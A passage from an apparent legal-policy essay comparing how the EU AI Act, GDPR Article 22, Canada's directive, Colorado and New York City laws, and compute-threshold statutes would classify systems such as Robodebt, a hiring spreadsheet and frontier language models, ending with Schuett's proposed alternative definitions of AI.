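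Anyone could have followed the calculation, but officials kept important facts from the people who might have stopped the scheme. The department responsible for social security policy had advised that using averages to decide entitlement was unlawful. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the policy department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

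Robodebt, like COMPAS, weakens the banks' argument that simple formulas need less regulation because people can check them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that where the government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and open its "business rules and algorithms" to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. These recommendations refer to automation, not AI, so they would cover a program that only calculates averages.

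### Robodebt under the AI Act

If a welfare agency in an EU country started the same scheme after the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, the use would plainly qualify as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, but the European Commission can amend it. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.

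The word "reclaim" describes exactly what Robodebt did. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission discusses checks after payment, which may show that someone has received too much and has to pay it back. One of its examples of a high-risk system compares an applicant's data with external databases and then decides on eligibility, much as Robodebt did with tax records.

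Robodebt would still avoid every high-risk duty because it falls outside the definition in Article 3(1), which the European Commission requires a system to meet before its use is considered. Recital 12 excludes rules set entirely by people, as all of Robodebt's were. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition also exclude forecasts that only take an average, which is how Robodebt estimated a fortnight's pay.

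Robodebt arguably does count as AI, because it inferred something in the ordinary sense when it concluded from an annual figure that a person had under-reported their earnings. This argument would be stronger in Texas, where the law uses "infers" without recital 12, than any for the hiring spreadsheet, which only adds up scores that people enter. In the EU the argument fails under the recital, because Robodebt's programmers had decided in advance what it would conclude from any pair of numbers.

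The result could change if the agency added a machine-learning model to choose whose records to check. The European Commission writes that when several AI systems jointly influence a decision about someone, "split architectures are assessed as a whole", so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. But this passage covers combinations of AI systems, and it is unclear whether adding one AI component would mean that the averaging rule is assessed too.

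EU legislators had a reason to limit the AI Act through its definition of AI. Without the definition, Annex III would extend the Act to ordinary software in benefits offices, and welfare administration is mostly a matter for national governments. National law on administrative decisions still protects the people affected, but Australia also had such law, and its Robodebt scheme ran for four years.

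### Examples from the benefits office

For systems that do count as AI, the draft guidelines are detailed. All of the following are European Commission examples.

| AI tool in a benefits office | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, for how long and how much | High-risk | It assesses eligibility |
| Flags possibly fraudulent claims for a human to investigate | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a payment |
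| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Answers a case handler's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It reports facts without assessing them |
| Translates applications | Exempt | The translation does not decide eligibility |
| Decides which official should handle a case | Not a listed use | It does not assess the applicant |

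A translation program therefore needs an exemption before it can avoid the high-risk rules, while a program that wrongly bills 400,000 people needs none.

A provider cannot take a listed use out of the high-risk class by having a person approve the output, because the Commission regards human oversight as a duty that comes with being high-risk. Under California's privacy rules, by contrast, a business can leave their scope by having a qualified person review each case. The EU's approach is harder to evade, because a regulator can establish a product's purpose more easily than how carefully a recruiter reviews its output. But it puts a tool that advises a careful official in the same class as one that replaces her.

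### The exemption and its limit

The exemptions in the table come from Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a "filter". A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if its provider can show that it does one of four things:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as turning scanned documents into text or detecting duplicates.
- **Improving work that a person has already finished**, such as polishing the language of a manager's completed promotion report.
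- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a type of claim.

Providers assess their own systems, and the European Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or giving them a score, goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Making a specific recommendation about a case goes beyond a preparatory task.

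Some of the draft's examples are still lenient. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. But an official with many cases may read only the summary, and a summary that omits a symptom can change the decision.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count, because profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement.

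The limit would apply to the hiring spreadsheet if a court decided that the version with weights fitted to past employees is AI. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the spreadsheet profiles applicants because it scores them to predict how well they will work. The employer therefore could not argue that three multiplications and an addition are a narrow procedural task. The same limit would apply to Robodebt if it were AI, because it estimated each person's income, which is part of their economic situation.

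The Act's risk criteria work well for simple systems because neither Annex III nor the profiling rule depends on how complicated a program is. Both would cover the spreadsheet and the averaging rule if the definition had not already excluded them or left their status unclear.

### Credit and fraud

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score. The European Commission includes scores that a credit agency produces and another company uses, for example to decide on a mortgage or a phone contract. It excludes scores for loans that people can do without, such as holiday loans, and systems that only set a price. A system that both assesses a borrower and sets the price is covered.

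A traditional scorecard gives points for things like income and payment history and compares the total with a limit. If a lender chose the points by hand, the scorecard is outside the definition of AI. If logistic regression produced them, the scorecard's status is unclear, for the reasons that have divided banks and civil-liberties groups. If regression counts as AI, there is little doubt that the scorecard is high-risk, because a credit score evaluates a person's reliability or economic situation and the exemption is not available.

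The treatment of fraud is less consistent. Point 5(b) excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, and the draft applies this exclusion even when the result later feeds into the credit assessment. Point 5(a) has no such exception, so a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims is high-risk. A false alarm could lead to a refused mortgage or the loss of a month's sickness benefit, but the Act treats only the benefits tool as high-risk. One justification is that a borrower can try another bank, while people on benefits have no alternative provider. This justification is weaker if several banks buy the same fraud detector.

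The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and it may still change. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final text will not bind the Court of Justice.

### New dates and a narrower safety test

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III uses, to December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament research service notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026. The delay also affects older software. Public authorities have until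 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, so a benefits program already in use could run for years before anyone has to test it.

The same regulation changed when AI in products counts as high-risk. An AI system in a product such as a machine or a medical device can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience, performance or service efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

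Three thermostats illustrate the change:

- **In a living room.** It keeps people comfortable, and a failure normally means a cold evening. It is not a safety component.
- **In a baby incubator.** It may work in exactly the same way, but a failure could kill. It is a safety component.
- **With a wireless connection.** Some radio products need an outside check because they could interfere with other equipment. The regulation now provides that a check required only for such reasons does not make a product high-risk.

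The mechanism does not change these results. A simple thermostat is still not AI, so none of the three is high-risk unless it also learns, as some modern models do. This gap is much less serious than the one Robodebt exposes, because medical-device law already requires an incubator's maker to show that the device is safe, whatever controls the heat. No comparable EU product law requires a welfare agency to test its arithmetic before sending out demands.

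### The right against automated decisions

The EU has an older rule that depends on the decision instead of the technology. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

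Robodebt fits the wording of Article 22, since a demand for repayment has a legal effect and the program issued it without a human decision. So does the hand-weighted hiring spreadsheet that rejects everyone below 70 points. Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A scheme like Robodebt could not have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law, because the law did not authorise its calculation.

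The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a company can add a person who approves whatever the program recommends. The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because it made no decision, and the lender could not explain it, because it had never seen the calculation.

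The Court did not need to ask whether SCHUFA's method was AI, so the dispute about logistic regression did not affect the result. By the same reasoning, a recruitment agency that sends employers scores from a hand-weighted spreadsheet makes automated decisions if the employers nearly always follow the scores. The ruling applies less directly when one employer both calculates the scores and reads the applications, but the question is still whether the recruiter has a real influence on the outcome.

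Article 22 of the GDPR covers the systems that a narrow AI definition leaves out, as defenders of such a definition often argue, but it protects people differently from the AI Act. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before anyone uses them. Article 22 mainly helps individuals who know that a program decided their case and are prepared to contest the decision. Robodebt also allowed people to object, and a large part of the trouble was that hundreds of thousands of them had to correct a mistake that one test on uneven incomes would have revealed.

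### Canada's list of techniques that excludes none

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019 and requires them to check a system before using it. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions. The definition gives a non-exhaustive list of example techniques, which begins with "rules-based systems" and includes regression, machine learning and neural networks.

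A department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high and irreversible impact. Higher levels bring more duties, such as outside review, fuller explanations and, at the top two levels, a final decision by a human.

Robodebt would fall within this definition. Its developers would have had to describe the calculation publicly and state how it could affect people, whereas the proposal that ministers approved did not mention averaging. The directive probably also covers a trivial program that helps an official work out a parking permit, but this adds little work because the lowest level has few requirements. In these cases, combining a broad scope definition with a graded risk criterion works as defenders of broad definitions say it will.

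The directive's main weakness is enforcement. It is an internal government policy that does not apply to private employers or banks, and departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems. Officials willing to mislead an Ombudsman could also give misleading answers to the questionnaire, although outsiders can more easily challenge a published answer.

### Colorado and New York City

As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act defined AI using the international inference wording, without recital 12. It reserved its main duties for systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. In 2025, legislators postponed its start before any company had to comply.

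The Act excluded calculators and spreadsheets from the high-risk class unless they make or substantially influence such a decision, a condition similar to California's. The exclusion suggests that legislators thought a spreadsheet could be an AI system, since otherwise they had no reason to exclude it. But a court would still have to find that adding up weighted scores is "inferring", so it remains unclear whether the hand-weighted hiring spreadsheet is an AI system. Robodebt's status is also unclear, although the case for counting it as one is stronger.

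New York City passed its hiring-tool law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers a "computational process" that comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, produces a score or similar simple output, and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

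The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 40% of men and 30% of women score at least 70 points on the fitted spreadsheet, women have an impact ratio of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

The city's rules narrow the definition twice. First, a computer must have helped identify the inputs and their relative importance, so the definition includes the spreadsheet with fitted weights but excludes the hand-weighted one, even though an auditor could calculate the same ratio for both. Second, a score "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score and an interview equal weight is not covered.

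In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the rules, because some may use no such tools and others may have concluded that a person makes the real decision. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, because the rules let each employer judge whether it is covered, and an employer that decides it isn't has to publish nothing.

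A decision-based definition is not enough by itself. Canada's directive covers assistance of any kind and requires a published assessment. New York City's law applies only when the score dominates the decision, and only the company has the evidence of that.

### Phone bills and an expert's software

Laws that regulate decisions could also cover too much. The Bulgarian phone-billing case, C-806/24, is a useful test because a billing program affects almost everyone but seldom does serious harm. Such a program multiplies minutes or data by a tariff and adds a monthly fee.

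The phone company's billing system falls outside the AI Act's definition for the same reason as Robodebt. Even if the Court of Justice read "infers" so widely that billing counted as AI, the system would not meet the risk criterion. Phone service can be an essential private service, but Annex III covers it only where a system assesses someone's creditworthiness. The right to an explanation of an individual decision, in Article 86, applies only to systems listed in that annex, so a customer who wants to know how the company calculated his fees would have to use consumer or data-protection law.

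Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated phone bills is less clear. A bill leads to an obligation to pay, but the software only applies the price the contract has already fixed. If the bill does count as a decision, the exception for contracts will usually allow it, with a right for the customer to have a person review it. That is a small burden, which most phone companies already accept when they handle complaints.

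The billing program and Robodebt both do simple arithmetic with personal data and send out a demand for payment. But the phone company counted the calls, while Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings. To separate them, a lawmaker could ask whether a program treats an estimate about a person as a fact. None of the definitions here includes that test directly, although the EU's profiling rule comes close.

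The table gives verdicts based on each law's wording, assuming the law governs the body using the system. For the AI Act, "inside" would mean high-risk.

| System | AI Act, high-risk | GDPR Article 22 | Canada | Colorado, 2024 text | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Outside | Inside | Inside | Unclear | Outside |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights set by hand, automatic rejection | Outside | Inside | Inside | Unclear | Outside |
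| Hiring spreadsheet, weights fitted to data, automatic rejection | Unclear | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Phone-billing program | Outside | Unclear | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Household thermostat | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The Court of Justice declared another reference about automated phone bills, C-502/25, inadmissible without ruling on the substance, so that case gives no guidance on the billing program.

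The third Bulgarian case, C-245/25, concerns a court expert's software in an insurance dispute. An expert is not a judge, but Annex III also includes AI used on behalf of a judicial authority to help research facts and apply the law. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "on behalf of" broadly to cover a private party that an authority has asked to support its work in a specific case, which fairly describes a court-appointed expert.

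A system falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act only if its provider intended it for a listed use, judging by evidence such as the instructions and sales material. A program sold to garages and insurers for estimating repair costs does not become high-risk just because an expert quotes its figure in court. If its provider advertised it for court reports, it could be high-risk, provided that it is AI. The exemption for preparatory tasks would not apply, because a specific evaluation of the disputed damage is more than preparation.

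## Compute thresholds applied to past and present models

Robodebt's central calculation was one division per person, while training one of today's leading language models takes more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Since 2023, several governments have used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models need the closest supervision.

These laws deal with dangers that depend on how capable a model is. California's SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers have no agreed test for that kind of capability, and recital 111 of the EU's AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*) acknowledges that a model's full range of abilities may only become clear after its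 release. Training compute is easier to establish. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, calls it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks.

A law with a compute threshold still needs to define what it covers. SB 53, a California statute on catastrophic risk, defines an "artificial intelligence model" with the state's usual wording about inference, and Michie's matchboxes meet that definition. The statute then applies its compute threshold as a risk criterion, which excludes the matchboxes.

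### Estimating training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a language model, the usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which accounts for the other four.

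OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23

The estimate works well for larger models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

However, using a model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, wrongly placing the model above the EU's main threshold of 10^25.

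A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, but outsiders often don't. When a company publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried that method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are good enough for studying trends but are poor evidence that a particular company has exceeded a legal threshold.

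### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23, as an indication | Can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Provider can contest it | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Broad training data and general abilities; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force |
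| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Cutting-edge technology and a significant risk to safety and rights | In force |

The EU uses its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to identify general-purpose models, whose providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on large datasets. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. GPT-3 passed it with 175 times as many parameters and a small fraction of the text. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission based the number on eight reference models, whose training took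 between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only a guide, because a model above it may lack the required generality and a model below it may have enough.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold that classification.

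California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law separates "frontier developers" from "large frontier developers", whose annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million. Every frontier developer has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases a new model, but only the large ones have all of them. A start-up that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on a training run but still has few customers therefore has fewer duties.

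The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a more elaborate test, which required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also covered distilled models, smaller models that learn from a larger one's output, if their computing cost more than $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 adopted California's definition of covered models and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, that state's revenue test.

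South Korea set its compute threshold in the decree that accompanies the AI Basic Act, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that, to qualify, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and present a significant risk. Korea's revenue and user tests only determine which foreign companies need a local representative, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

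In 2026, members of the US Congress made three major proposals on the most advanced models, but none is law. Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) that each would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York thresholds would remain in place under any of them.

### Models on the scale

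| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 × 10^21 | None |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
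| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared misuse, yet the model's compute is one-fiftieth of the lowest threshold in force today.

Two of the verdicts are unclear because of the estimates. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the Californian threshold. Inflection-2's developer reported 10^25, but the EU presumption applies only above that figure. The company said its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, below the EU threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it performs better than its predecessor.

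By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. Its list of models at or above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and it could not rule out another 22. The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that, according to the Korean government, no model in the world yet met the country's 10^26 standard. Either the government did not accept the estimate for Grok-3 or it was also applying the other conditions.

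In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That probably reflects secrecy more than a pause in growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the Californian threshold.

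### Old models that stay above the line

At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run increases tenfold in about 17 months. Many ordinary products therefore soon pass a threshold that only the leading model once passed. Epoch AI's median projection in 2025 was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative case and 80 in its aggressive case) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

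Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. That is a factor of 3.3 over three years, so the chips for a 10^25 run now cost less than a third of what they did three years ago. New York's original cost condition would have partly corrected for this, because the law would have stopped covering a 10^26 run once it cost less than $100 million.

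The mismatch between a threshold's number and its purpose is clearest in the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best openly downloadable models of 2024 and is far behind the best of 2026, but its training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 operations stays the same. Companies that released models above the threshold before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, by which time Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk duties. The provider can contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities, which should be easy for an outdated model, but it still has to submit its argument to the Commission for review.

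Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The Commission can raise the threshold but at the time had not committed to doing so.

### Newer models that slip under it

A compute threshold that is too low mostly creates extra paperwork. It is more serious when a threshold misses a small, recent model that can do what worried lawmakers about the large ones.

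When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it published the model's scores next to those of o3-mini, a small model released a month earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training compute was more than six times the EU threshold and that o3-mini's was probably below it. OpenAI gave o3-mini extra reinforcement learning, and the model works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

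| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Multilingual MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The small model did clearly better on problems with checkable answers and worse on broad knowledge and messier tasks. Training compute therefore still indicated which model was better at some tasks, but it was a poor guide to ability in mathematics and science, which should matter most for a law on catastrophic risk.

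DeepSeek's models show how little extra computing such a change can take. In January 2025 the company released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to V3. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test on which V3 had scored 39.2%. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training took about 147,000 hours of chip time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for V3. Under another EU rule, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. An outside company that made the same improvement to V3 would probably have stayed far below that limit.

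DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train a version of Qwen2.5-32B, a technique called distillation. The Chinese company Alibaba had trained the original model on at most 18 trillion tokens, which by the formula took no more than 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the mathematics test, while GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, scored 9.3%. Adding all the compute used for R1 would bring the distilled model's total to about 7 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold.

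Better data and design also reduce the compute a model needs. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24. It estimated 2 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B, which had used less than a third of that. The method underestimated the compute of some other models, so these two cases don't prove a general rule, but both models performed like those the EU presumes to be risky and used too little compute for that presumption to apply.

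Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because of smaller models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that GLM-5.3, an openly downloadable Chinese model, performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. That comparison is about dates rather than compute, and GLM-5.3 may itself exceed 10^25, but it does show that other developers can soon reproduce a capability of a model covered by a threshold.

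Thresholds based on training compute do not count computation at run time. A company can let the same model reason for longer, or run many copies on one problem, without changing its training total. The capacity to do this is growing quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Longer reasoning has also weakened the link between benchmark scores and training compute, so Epoch AI does not use benchmark results to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1.

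### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the numbers become outdated. They argue that a regulator has to decide whom to examine before it can examine anyone, and that no other test is as cheap or available as early. A capability test, for example, needs a finished model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page gives the EU's version of the argument. Developers allocate compute in advance, so they know before training ends, and often before it begins, that a model will cross the threshold.

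The thresholds also reliably exclude simple systems, and all six test systems fall clearly outside every one. ELIZA, MYCIN and the hand-weighted hiring spreadsheet involved no training. Fitting the spreadsheet's weights to a thousand past hires might take two million operations, and 10^23 is about 50 million billion times as many. Deep Blue searched during play, not training. Even if a court counted that search, at 200 million positions a second and a generous thousand operations per position, the machine would have had to play nonstop for 1.6 million years to reach 10^25.

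*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt and favors oversight based on performance. That is a fair criticism of a law that relies on compute alone. It is weaker against the EU's rules, under which exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate a capable model that is below the threshold. This designation power is the important safeguard, because the dangerous cases are the capable models that a threshold misses, but it works only if officials test models that no company has to report. California's definition has no equivalent, so SB 53 does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever it can do.

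Compute thresholds suit laws about the most capable models but would be useless in laws about automated decisions. Robodebt, a credit scorecard and a spreadsheet that rejects applicants fall as far below the thresholds as the thermostat does, so a legislature that defined AI in general by compute would exempt all of them.

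## Proposed replacements and powers to amend

Neither compute thresholds nor the EU's definition of AI covers programs like Robodebt. Legal scholars and computer scientists have suggested four ways to replace or supplement that definition. A replacement also has to work for recent products, so the tests below include an agent built on a language model. Such an agent takes an instruction like "find me a cheaper phone contract", works out the steps and carries them out through the user's accounts.

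### Designs, uses and capabilities

Schuett, who would drop the word "AI" from the scope of laws, wants lawmakers to name whatever causes the risk they have in mind. He sorts the causes into three groups and gives sample definitions for each:

- **Design**, or how people make the system. Supervised learning, for example, means learning a function from labelled pairs of inputs and outputs. He also defines unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without feedback, and reinforcement learning.
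- **Use.** His examples are facial recognition and autonomous driving, for which an industry standard already sets out six levels of automation.
- **Capability.** One example is physical interaction, the ability to sense the surroundings and act on them. Others are making decisions without human involvement and making decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

These definitions are quick to apply. The hiring spreadsheet with fitted weights uses supervised learning, because the employer labelled each past hire as good or bad, but the hand-weighted one does not. The thermostat is capable of physical interaction, which shows that a definition based on a capability alone can cover too much. Schuett makes the same point with vending machines and industrial robots.

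He graded the three groups against his six requirements. All three meet the requirements for precision, understandability and practicability. Only the group based on uses meets the requirement on over-inclusion, and none meets the one on under-inclusion. He therefore recommends combining elements, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

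Combining elements makes a law more precise, but each added condition also excludes more systems. A law on recruitment systems based on supervised learning would not cover the hand-weighted spreadsheet. Schuett might accept that, since he thinks a recruitment system based on a simple statistical approach poses less risk than one based on supervised learning. But logistic regression is both a simple statistical approach and a form of supervised learning, so it is unclear from his comparison how to treat the fitted spreadsheet.

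The capabilities Schuett lists make a better combination. A law on decisions that are made without human involvement and significantly affect a person would cover Robodebt and both spreadsheets when they reject applicants automatically, but not the thermostat or the games. Schuett took these elements from the EU's data protection law, so a company could likewise avoid the law by adding a person who approves whatever the program recommends. The combination also misses ELIZA presented as a therapist and MYCIN giving bad advice to a trusting doctor, and each would need its own rule.

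Agents are hard to regulate by use, because the same agent might sort job applications and order groceries. Capabilities are a better basis for regulating them. Schuett compares an assistant that reminds people of their friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. A regulator can tell which kind an agent is by checking what its user has allowed it to do.

He is less successful with future systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. He suggests regulating them through capabilities such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". The Pegasus version of MENACE met that definition in the 1960s by improving its own play at noughts and crosses.

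### The European Law Institute's three factors

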